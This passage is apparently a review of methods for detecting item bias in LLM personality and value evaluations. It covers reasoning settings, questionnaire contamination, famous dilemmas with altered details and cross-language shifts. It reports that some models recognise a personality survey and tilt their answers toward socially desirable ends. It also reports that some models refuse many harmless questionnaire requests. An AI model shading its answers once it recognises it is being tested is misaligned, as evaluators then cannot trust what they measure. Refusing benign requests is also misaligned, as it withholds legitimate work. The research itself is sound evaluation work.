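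The task is a better explanation. On an exam item, the accuracy gap depends on how strongly the content favours the right answer as well as on the position preference. Suppose that reasoning doubles a model's preference for the first option from 0.5 to 1 logit. On a two-option exam item, it also raises the content's advantage for the right answer from 1 to 4 logits. On a dilemma, the content stays evenly balanced. The choice equation then predicts how much moving the keyed option from second to first place raises the chance of picking it:

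| Item | Without reasoning (percentage points) | With reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam item | 20 | 4 |
| Evenly balanced dilemma | 24 | 46 |

The stronger preference barely shows in the exam results but nearly doubles the order effect on the dilemma. Reasoning could still help with dilemmas if it revealed a real difference between the options, because the content term would then grow there too. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, content gained influence but position gained more, so the two studies can both be right.

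Trained reasoning may work better than prompted reasoning. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, but their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from only two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove. On value dilemmas, the main evidence comes from Won and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the option letter far less often with reasoning enabled, but the client also changed. A cleaner test would give one model the same dilemmas in both orders, through the same interface, with no reasoning, prompted reasoning and trained reasoning.

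### When "off" is not off

A comparison between families also assumes that the reasoning setting does the same thing in each. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined what six models write when thinking mode is off. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text before each final answer contained a step of inference, and five human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking off and no instruction against explaining, visible reasoning still appeared in about 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and almost 100% of replies to open-ended questions.

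On the four-option MMLU questions, the share of replies with visible reasoning depended on both the model and the subject:

| Model, thinking off | Humanities (%) | Social sciences (%) | Science and mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.6 | 16.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1 | 10.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.8 | 49.6 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7 | 69.2 | 83.5 |

If an evaluator ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on humanities questions with thinking on and then off, they would mostly be comparing reasoned answers with direct ones. On science questions, both models would often reason even with thinking off.

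When Lei and colleagues told the models to answer directly without any reasoning, the share of multiple-choice replies with visible reasoning fell to about 5%. But forcing a direct answer can change the answer. When the researchers began the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an open answer box, mean accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 59.9%, compared with 77.7% when thinking was simply switched off. An evaluator who forces a bare letter may therefore record choices that the model would not make with thinking simply switched off.

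Instructions to reason can also fail. With thinking mode off, a step-by-step prompt restored visible reasoning in most of the models, but GPT-5.4 usually still gave bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The same chain-of-thought prompt could therefore produce reasoned answers from one model family and direct answers from another. These experiments cover only visible reasoning on questions with right answers.

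### Comparing families without a common setting

Some models have no setting that turns reasoning off. Madur tested Gemini 3 Flash instead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro because Pro doesn't allow the minimal setting. Reasoning also can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and according to Inspect's documentation, default effort ranges from none to maximum across models. An evaluator who keeps the defaults may therefore compare one family's immediate answers with answers another family gave after long reasoning, but requiring no reasoning excludes some models.

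Models can reason by very different amounts even when their settings have similar names. Madur aimed for light reasoning in every model, but mean token use still differed 80-fold between models. A shared token limit wouldn't fix this, because it sets only a maximum, and Claude used about 3% of its allowance.

A more practical approach is to run each model at several of the settings it allows, record how many tokens it uses, and repeat one setting to measure ordinary variation between runs. Reasoning is unlikely to be the cause if two model families differ on a fairness item whether or not they reason, but it is the first cause to suspect if they differ only when one reasons and the other doesn't. GPT-6 Astra's answers are best compared with those other models give after reasoning, though it is unknown how much reasoning changed GPT-6 Astra's answers.

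## Probes for memorised test items

Evaluators often take their items from published questionnaires and well-known moral dilemmas, which probably appear in models' training data. If one model family has learned more about an item than another, the two families may answer it differently even when their trait levels are equal.

### Four kinds of familiarity

A short version of the Big Five Inventory, a widely used personality questionnaire, includes the statement "I see myself as someone who is reserved". A model's training data may contain this wording, because papers and websites print such items, sometimes next to typical answers. The model may then repeat a published answer, which a newly written item doesn't have.

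The model may also have memorised how the item is scored. If it has memorised that agreeing with "reserved" lowers the extraversion score, it can choose answers that produce a certain profile. With a new item, it would have to infer the scoring from the item's meaning, although that is often easy.

A third possibility is that the model recognises a personality test and gives the answers expected of a good assistant. This can also affect new items that read like a questionnaire, so only items that look like ordinary requests avoid the problem.

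Finally, the model may have learned a stock answer. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. A model that has read many arguments for pulling the lever may give that answer without considering the details of the case, even if someone has changed them so that the answer no longer fits. The model will not have a stock answer to a new dilemma unless the dilemma resembles an old one.

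### Recall of four questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They ran each of five tasks three times:

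- Reconstruction: the model gets the questionnaire's name and an item number, and has to write out the item. A second program scores how close the result is in meaning to the original, with 1 for identical texts.
- Masked keyword: the model sees an item with its most informative word hidden and has to supply that word.
- Trait matching: the model says which of the questionnaire's traits an item measures.
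- Scoring rule: the model gets an item, its trait and the answer options, and has to state how many points each option earns.
- Target score: the model has to pick the option that earns a given score.

For the last two tasks, the tables give the average error in points. The definition column shows how similar the items are to a short textbook definition of the trait they measure, which Han and colleagues use as a baseline for reconstruction.

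| Questionnaire | Reconstruction similarity | Similarity of a plain definition | Keywords recovered (%) | Scoring-rule error | Target-score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 34 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 57 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| MFQ | 0.17 | 0.30 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SD-3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 31 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Han and colleagues conclude that most of the models are contaminated, and that BFI-44 and PVQ-40 show it most strongly. But the average reconstruction was no more similar to the real item (0.31) than a plain definition was (0.32), so most models seem to have written something on the right theme instead of recalling the text. GPT-5 is an exception on BFI-44, where its reconstructions had a similarity of 0.67 and a language model rated them 5.74 on a scale from 1 to 6. Seventeen of the other models were rated about 2 or less. GPT-5's reconstructions of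 PVQ-40 items were rated only 2.77, but it recovered 88% of that questionnaire's keywords, so it may have memorised the items without their numbers.

The ranges below cover the models in each family, averaged over the four questionnaires.

| Family | Models | Reconstruction similarity | Keywords recovered (%) | Scoring-rule error | Target-score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.21–0.56 | 27–79 | 0.01–0.85 | 0.10–1.21 |
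| Claude | 2 | 0.34–0.46 | 64–65 | 0.05–0.16 | 0.35–0.47 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0.25–0.33 | 33–45 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.44–0.81 |
| GLM | 3 | 0.20–0.41 | 26–31 | 0.12–0.41 | 0.13–0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 0.10–0.16 | 33–35 | 1.34–2.29 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | 0.20–0.34 | 18–30 | 0.21–1.06 | 0.12–0.23 |

Refusals make the reconstruction column unreliable for Claude and Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused at least 93% of reconstruction requests on every questionnaire, and the Llama models refused 69–98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest similarity in the study, 0.95 on MFQ, but it refused so often that this figure is based on three replies out of 96.

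The keyword task gives the clearest sign that families differ in recall, with GPT-5 at 79%, both Claude models at about 65% and the Llama models at about a third. The eight OpenAI models, though, differ more from one another than most families do. A model can also guess some keywords from the rest of the sentence, as the models in Ovcharov's experiment found correct answers from the options alone. Running the task on newly written items of the same form would show how much guessing contributes to the scores.

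The scoring tasks are weaker evidence of memorisation. Models averaged 0.94 out of 1 when matching items to traits, but anyone who understands the word "talkative" can connect it with extraversion. The scoring-rule prompt also named the trait and told the model to reverse the points where necessary, so a capable reader could score an unpublished item. For example, Qwen3-235B recovered the fewest keywords of any model, yet its target-score error of 0.12 was among the lowest.

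Large errors don't necessarily show ignorance either. Llama 3.1 405B's scoring-rule error on BFI-44 was 2.25 points. Guessing would give an error of 1.60 and listing every scale backwards would give 2.40, so the model may have understood the scale and written the scores in the wrong order.

### Recognising a personality survey

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024) tested whether models recognise a survey and whether their answers change when they do. The study used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions per prompt. From five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was 55% for PaLM 2, an older Google model, and 45% for GPT-3.5.

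As the number of questions per prompt grew, the answers moved towards the ends of the scales that people find desirable. When the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores on the other four traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations.

Longer prompts could change answers for other reasons, for example because the model keeps its answers consistent with one another. Salecha and colleagues therefore also told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey. Its answers then shifted even when the prompt contained a single question, about as much as they did with five questions and no such disclosure. This is fairly good evidence that recognising the survey was enough to change the answers.

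Going from one question to ten shifted answers by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3.5 recognised the survey less than half the time, but its answers shifted more than Haiku's, so recognition alone doesn't predict how far a model's answers shift.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) finds a large amount of socially desirable answering in nine models that answered on ordinary rating scales, and proposes a questionnaire that pairs equally desirable statements. The paper reproduces the earlier tilt towards desirable answers but doesn't repeat the five-question recognition test, so it doesn't establish that recognition causes the tilt in those models.

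### Original items against rewritten ones

If a model's answers depend on an item's exact wording, paraphrasing the item should change them. Salecha and colleagues paraphrased their questionnaire by hand and found similar levels of desirability bias, which is evidence against memorised wording as the cause. Recognition could still be the cause, because a model may recognise a paraphrased item as a personality item.

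Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote items from established questionnaires to make the traits they measured less obvious. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS series. After the rewriting, the models answered less consistently across items meant to measure the same trait. Song and colleagues infer that some of the original consistency came from wording that let the models recognise the trait and give the desirable answer.

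Rewritten items that hide their trait may also measure it less well, though, which would lower consistency with no change in how the model treats tests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, warns that reworded and newly generated items can miss the trait or also measure something irrelevant, and that researchers rarely check for this.

*Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to reword five questionnaires to avoid contamination, and required a similarity score of at least 0.7 between each original and its rewording. A similarity score can stay high when one word reverses the meaning, so this automatic check may miss such changes. Using GPT-4o to write the items could also favour OpenAI's models over others.

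Song and colleagues also compared the questionnaires with items that don't look like a test. They took real user queries, each with five possible replies that earlier human raters had linked to particular values and traits, and measured the probability each model assigned to each reply. Two questionnaires measuring the same values or traits gave similar rankings of them for a given model, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities were only 0.11 to 0.31.

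This comparison changes the task and the scoring method as well as the familiarity of the items, so it can't show that familiarity caused the gap. The gap also varied within a model family. For the five personality traits on BFI-44, the correlation was 0.90 for the larger Qwen 3 model and −0.50 for the smaller one, though correlations across only five traits are very noisy.

### Famous dilemmas with changed details

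Famous dilemmas can make models look more alike than they are. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models pulled the lever in the trolley problem and one declined to choose. When pressed, all eight approved of Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife in another classic dilemma. The models may share these views, or they may have learned the same stock answers. If they learned stock answers, the items show no bias between model families, but they also can't show which family gives more weight to the greater good.

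Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, varied the wording of the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people is to push a large person off a bridge. He put each version to four OpenAI models 100 times. One version only named the dilemma and asked "Should I" do it. Another described the scene without naming it, and a third kept the name but asked whether the act is morally permissible. The table shows how often the models endorsed sacrificing one person.

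| Model | Trolley: named (%) | Trolley: described (%) | Trolley: named, "permissible" (%) | Footbridge: named (%) | Footbridge: described (%) | Footbridge: named, "permissible" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate of 14% mainly to refusals triggered by the request for advice, since 69% of its replies to the original prompt gave no clear answer. The rate rose to 99% when only the question changed and the famous name stayed, so the jump to 100% need not be an effect of the name.

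Refusals explain less of the difference in the footbridge dilemma. o3-mini refused 86% of the named prompts and none of the described ones, but among the answers it gave, the share in favour of pushing still rose from 2 of 14 on named prompts to 71 of 100 on described ones. For o3, it rose from 5 of 45 to 43 of 70. The missing replies may differ from the others, so these shares are only a rough check. The described scene is also as famous as the name, so the experiment removes the label but leaves the familiar story in place.

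In another version, Himmelreich reversed the meanings of the answers, so that "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone. GPT-4o-mini still answered "Yes" 91% of the time. Its perfect score on the ordinary trolley prompts may therefore reflect a bias towards the word "Yes" rather than a memorised answer to the dilemma.

Changing the facts is a better test of stock answers. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from published studies and altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, to change the meaning. For example, someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They had 374 people rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. One of the models, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 70B further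 trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

| Rater | Correlation between original and altered ratings | Average change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |

People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81. It also rated closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as negatively as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

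Schröder and colleagues note that the models changed their ratings by different amounts and on different scenarios, but they tested only whether each model's correlation differed significantly from people's. By the same kind of test, which treats the correlations as independent, the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Llama is more than five standard errors, so these two models differ in how much they respond to the changed words. The difference may have nothing to do with memory, because a model that takes "shave" for a typing error, or reads carelessly, would also respond less to changed words in an unpublished scenario. Schröder and colleagues didn't test new scenarios altered in the same way, which would have separated the two explanations.

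In July 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai reported a similar problem with medical riddles and ethics cases. When they changed a well-known case so that the usual dilemma no longer arose, models often gave the familiar answer anyway. A stock answer is easier to identify in these altered cases than in an ordinary value item because the change makes it wrong.

### From recall to an effect on choices

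If a model can recall an item, it has been exposed to that item or something close to it, but it might have chosen the same answer without that exposure. GPT-5 can probably recite much of BFI-44 and still answer it as it would answer new items on the same traits. A model that can't reproduce an item may still have absorbed a typical answer to it. Han and colleagues leave the effect of memorisation on answers to future work.

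None of these studies shows that familiarity with test items changes choices more in some model families than in others when trait levels are equal. Han and colleagues found differences in recall, and Salecha and colleagues found differences in the shift towards desirable answers, but neither group compared old items with new ones. Himmelreich tested only one developer's models.

The missing comparison is between a famous item and a new one about the same conflict. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) provides one such pair, the trolley decision and an equivalent choice in an airplane crash. But a new story may differ from the old one in ways that affect everyone's answer, and rewriting may itself change answers. An evaluator can allow for both by also writing some items from scratch, keeping them private, and rewriting those too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives instructions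 for a milder control, which changes one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather, and leaves the rest recognisable.

With L for the average log-odds of the keyed option, the familiarity effect for family g is then

F<sub>g</sub> = (L<sub>famous</sub> − L<sub>famous, rewritten</sub>) − (L<sub>new</sub> − L<sub>new, rewritten</sub>).

Here is an invented result, in logits:

| | Famous item | Famous item, rewritten | New item | New item, rewritten | F |
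|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Family 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The families answer the new items identically, which suggests equal trait levels. Rewriting those items lowers each family's score by 0.2 logits. Rewriting the famous item lowers Family 1's score by 0.6 logits more than Family 2's. This 0.6-logit difference is the item bias due to familiarity, provided that the rewritten famous item is unfamiliar to both families and keeps its meaning.

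All the versions should run at the same time. When Himmelreich repeated a trolley prompt after nine days, GPT-4o's rate of "Yes" had fallen from 30% to 14%, although OpenAI's interface showed the same model version. The design also needs about 1,000 replies to each version to detect half a logit of bias on one item, compared with about 250 per model when only two averages are compared, because F<sub>1</sub> − F<sub>2</sub> combines eight. Spreading the replies over 20 sets of items would require only about 50 per version, but it would measure the average effect of fame rather than the bias of any one item.

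## The same items administered in several languages

If two model families answer a dilemma alike in English but differently in Spanish, there are three possible reasons. The Spanish item may mean something slightly different. One of the models may handle Spanish less well, because it was trained on less Spanish text, splits Spanish words into more tokens, or had little Spanish in its later training as an assistant. Or one of the models may really express different values in Spanish.

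### Separating the translation from the language

An evaluator can narrow down the cause by making several comparisons with the same model:

| Comparison | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|
| The same item, asked again | Sampling noise |
| An item and its paraphrase in the same language | Noise, wording |
| Two independent translations into the same language | Noise, the translators' choices |
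| An English item and its translation | All of the above, the model's handling of the language, the disposition it expresses |

The first three comparisons provide a baseline for the fourth. If a model's answers change as much between two English wordings as between English and Spanish, the Spanish result needs no special explanation. If they change much more between English and Spanish, the cause may still be either poor handling of Spanish or a different disposition in Spanish.

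For item bias, the important quantity is how much the gap between two models changes with the language. With L as a model's score or log-odds on an item, this is

(L<sub>1, Spanish</sub> − L<sub>1, English</sub>) − (L<sub>2, Spanish</sub> − L<sub>2, English</sub>).

A mistranslation that makes both models agree more by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it biases the comparison if the models react to it differently, for example because one has memorised the English questionnaire and recovers the intended meaning.

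### Five models on the Political Compass

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* makes all four comparisons. The researchers gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass in the official English, Spanish and French versions. Eighteen statements count towards an economic score, where lower means further left, and 43 towards a social score, where lower means more libertarian. The models chose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers sent each statement in a separate call, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They ran the questionnaire four times at a temperature of 0.5 and got 3,711 usable answers of the 3,720 planned.

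The table shows how far each model's position moved from its English position. An asterisk means that the shift's 95% interval, computed by resampling the items, excludes zero, so the shift doesn't depend on a few statements.

| Model | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13* | +4.78* | +0.64 | +4.18* |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.94 | −1.46* | −2.41* |
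| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −1.72* | −0.58 | −0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.31 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72* | −1.31 | −1.21* | −2.04* |

All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, and all stayed on the libertarian side except GPT-3.5 in French. But neither language moved all the models in the same direction. French moved GPT-3.5 far to the right and GPT-5.2 to the left, so even models from the same developer shifted differently. Sampling noise can't explain the larger shifts, because every shift marked with an asterisk is more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs.

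The shifts also changed how the models rank. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, four reversed order between English and Spanish on each axis. Between English and French, four reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English rankings predicted the Spanish and French ones poorly.

But counting pairs can overstate how widespread the instability is. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which was furthest right in English and furthest left in Spanish, while the other four models kept their order. Some other reversals are between models that were nearly tied, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were only 0.064 units apart on the English social axis.

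### How much comes from translation and wording

To find out whether the official translations caused the shifts, the researchers retranslated the English statements with DeepL, a machine translation program. In Spanish, DeepL's wording differed from the official translation for 55 of the 62 statements. The models' answers changed little between the official and machine versions. For each model, the researchers correlated the average answers to the two versions across the 62 items. Most correlations were between 0.93 and 0.97, but GPT-3.5's in French was 0.83.

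A correlation can miss a shift that affects all items equally, so the positions matter too. With the official versions, 13 shifts across all three language pairs held up under item resampling at a looser 90% interval, and 12 of them also held up with the machine translations. The sizes of the shifts under the two sets of translations correlated at 0.94 or more across the five models. GPT-3.5 is an outlier that inflates these correlations. Without it, the correlation for the French economic shifts falls from above 0.98 to about 0.85. Both sets of shifts also subtract the same English scores, so any chance variation in the English runs appears in both.

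The researchers also checked the official Spanish version for changes in meaning before looking at any answers, and flagged ten of the 62 items. These items accounted for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, not much more than their share of the questionnaire. Leaving them out didn't reverse any shift that had held up under resampling. The movement was still uneven across items, since five of the 18 economic items accounted for 57% of it.

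Paraphrasing had a larger effect than translation into another language. The researchers paraphrased each language version by having DeepL translate it into German and back. When they did this to the English statements, four of the five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 units to the right on the economic axis. The average shift between English and Spanish, ignoring direction, was only 0.8 units. The researchers collected the answers to the paraphrases in separate sessions, so wording may not explain all of the movement. But rewording the English statements can move a model on this axis at least as much as switching to Spanish typically does.

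The same test helps explain GPT-3.5's low correlation of 0.83 between the two French versions. The model's answers to original and paraphrased statements correlated at only 0.79 to 0.82 in all three languages, so the low French figure may reflect a general sensitivity to wording rather than a problem with French.

The published shifts also show how translation and wording affect the gap between two models. In the table below, a positive number means the first model moved right, or toward the authoritarian end, relative to Mistral Large when the language changed from English.

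| Model compared with Mistral Large | Axis and language | Official versions | Machine translation | Paraphrases in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Economic, Spanish | +3.8 | +3.8 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Economic, French | +6.1 | +7.4 | +4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Social, Spanish | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Social, French | +6.2 | +5.8 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Economic, Spanish | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
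| GPT-5.2 | Economic, French | −0.4 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Social, Spanish | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Social, French | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.5 |

GPT-3.5's French shifts stay large whichever version the evaluator uses, so they probably depend on the language itself. Its Spanish economic shift relative to Mistral Large persists after retranslation, but paraphrasing shrinks it by more than half. For the newer GPT-5.2, every change is smaller than 1.7 units, and the French economic one has no stable direction. An evaluator who tested only GPT-3.5 would greatly overestimate how much language matters for GPT-5.2.

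Changing the questionnaire has a similar effect to changing the wording. The models' positions also depended on the language on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish. GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5, which had hardly moved on the Political Compass, now moved to the left. Only Mistral Large had a robust leftward shift in Spanish on both tests. These shifts therefore can't be used as fixed corrections for a model's Spanish answers.

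### A study that found few differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found much less variation. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They presented each statement in 72 wordings, which combined paraphrases, negations, reversed answer orders and different instructions, and collected 30 answers to each wording. Of 15 models, they kept the six that passed at least half the tests for consistency across wordings.

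Overall political position did not differ significantly between English and any of the other languages. Among the eight policy issues, environmental protection showed the clearest difference, with more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When Weeber and colleagues tested each model separately, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed significant differences between languages, and only on the environment and the welfare state.

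Both studies tested GPT-3.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, although the versions may differ. Averaging over 72 wordings is a better explanation. If much of a language shift depends on how one version phrases a statement, averaging over many phrasings will remove that part. The answer format probably matters too. Weeber and colleagues recorded only agreement or disagreement, whereas a model's Political Compass score can also change when its answer moves from "agree" to "strongly agree".

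Their tests could also have missed real shifts. For individual models, they used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the distribution of positions in each language without pairing each statement with its translation. Suppose a model's positions on the 32 environmental statements range from −1 to +1, and all of them move by 0.1 in German. An unpaired test would probably miss this shift, which a paired test would easily detect.

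The result for overall position comes from a regression with Mixtral 8x7B as the reference model and separate terms for each combination of model and language. In such a regression, the main language terms usually describe only the reference model, and differences between models appear in the combination terms. Some of the combination terms were significant, and Weeber and colleagues warn that language effects may differ between models. For item bias, these terms matter more than the lack of an overall language effect.

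The two studies are therefore compatible. Many shifts an evaluator finds with one wording would probably shrink with several wordings, but a language could still affect some models differently from others.

### Chinese and English items, including those without an answer

Language can also determine whether a model answers at all. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models 157 items from seven questionnaires on personality and moral attitudes, in Chinese and English, and repeated each questionnaire five times. The models could reply "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI system.

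The models left 17.2% of items unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese. All nine left more unanswered in English, but the difference varied widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 44.9% unanswered in English and 30.7% in Chinese, while Kimi-K2 left 34.1% and 6.5%. The gap between these two models was 11 percentage points in English and 24 in Chinese.

These rates depend on how many times the researchers asked. Shao and colleagues repeated a request up to five times if the reply was a refusal, "N/A" or unreadable, and kept the first valid answer. If each attempt is independent, a model that declines an item 90% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese will leave it unanswered after five attempts 59% of the time in English (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and 17% in Chinese (0.7<sup>5</sup>). The gap grows from 20 points to 42. If the model instead declines 50% and 30% of the time, the final rates are 3% and 0.2%,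 and the gap nearly disappears.

Shao and colleagues also compared the two languages item by item. They paired the Chinese and English answers from the same model and run, and estimated separate effects of model, language and their combination on each item's score. They also counted the pairs in which the model answered in only one language, and used McNemar's test to check whether answers were missing more often in one language than the other. Language effects on scores and missing answers were concentrated in a subset of items and varied between models.

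This is close to a direct search for item bias, but Shao and colleagues note that it isn't a conventional DIF analysis, because they didn't match the models on an underlying trait. The test for missing answers also counts repeated runs of one model as separate evidence. For example, if DeepSeek and Kimi decline an item in all five English runs and answer it in all five Chinese runs, while the other seven models show no effect, then ten pairs differ in one direction and none in the other. An exact version of the test gives p = 0.002 for that item, before correction for multiple testing.

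Shao and colleagues dropped missing answers when calculating trait scores, so a model's Chinese and English scores may come from different items. In Chinese, the models scored higher on loyalty, purity and dominance, among other traits. The models left 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items unanswered across both languages, so some of these differences may come from which items the models answered. That explanation is much weaker for dominance, where they left less than 3.4% of items unanswered.

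The models nevertheless kept recognisable patterns in both languages. A classifier trained on each model's English answers and omissions identified the model from its Chinese questionnaire up to 78% of the time. Training on Chinese and testing on English gave up to 73% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. These patterns include which items a model declines to answer, so they don't show that the questionnaires measure the same traits in both languages.

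### Poor handling or a different disposition

Even with an accurate translation and full answers, it is hard to tell whether a model has misunderstood an item or expresses a different value in that language. For *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas in which one action upholds a social value prominent in China, such as the rule of law, and the other conflicts with it. Language students checked the translations from Chinese into five other languages. Four open models rated how well the value-upholding action matched their own choice. The table gives the average ratings for four of the languages, apparently rescaled to a maximum of 100.

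| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral 7B comes last in Chinese, by 24 points, and first in Russian. Its training data were mainly English, so it may read Chinese badly. It may also rate all actions lower in Chinese. Ratings of the conflicting actions would test this, because a general tendency toward low ratings would lower those too. An evaluator could also add a factual question to each dilemma, such as which action helps more people. If both families answer it correctly in Chinese and still differ more than they do in English, misunderstanding is a less likely cause.

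Some evidence suggests that the opinions themselves change with the language of the prompt. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) asked eight models to estimate what percentage of answers each option would receive on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. It used the survey's own translations and compared the estimates with the answers of people in ten countries. Prompting in a country's language brought the estimates closer to its people's answers in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

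When the models were not told to imitate anyone, the average match for China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. The gain was 0.052 for DeepSeek-V3 but only 0.007 for Aya 23. Telling the models in English to answer as a person from China raised the average almost as much, to 0.836. For Germany, both methods gave 0.861. The models may therefore be using the language as a cue for whose opinions to report, rather than holding different opinions in that language.

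The translation could also be the cause. People in China answered the Chinese questionnaire, so if its wording makes an answer more attractive, it could shift both their answers and the model's in the same direction. The model's answers would then match theirs more closely without any change in the model's disposition.

A training experiment by Weeber and colleagues suggests that languages share much of what determines a model's political answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 to favour left-wing or right-wing answers, using only English statements from party manifestos. The answers then moved in the trained direction in all five languages tested, with few significant differences between them. The training data contained equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing answers and both answer orders, so the models couldn't have learned merely to agree or to prefer one position. But if training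 moves every language by the same amount, any differences that existed beforehand remain, so the result is consistent with a constant offset in each language.

### Languages as the groups in a DIF analysis

When items have right answers, any change between languages has to come from the translation or from how models handle the language, not from their dispositions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested just over 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and exam questions in seven languages (Global MMLU). It estimated each item's difficulty separately in every language.

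Some languages are harder for the models overall, so the researchers first used a set of anchor items to put the difficulties on a common scale. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. The researchers then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than expected from the anchors.

| Benchmark | Tested items with DIF relative to English, average (%) | Range across languages (%) | Average shift in difficulty (logits) |
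|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3 | 34–63 | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8 | 21–69 | 1.50 |

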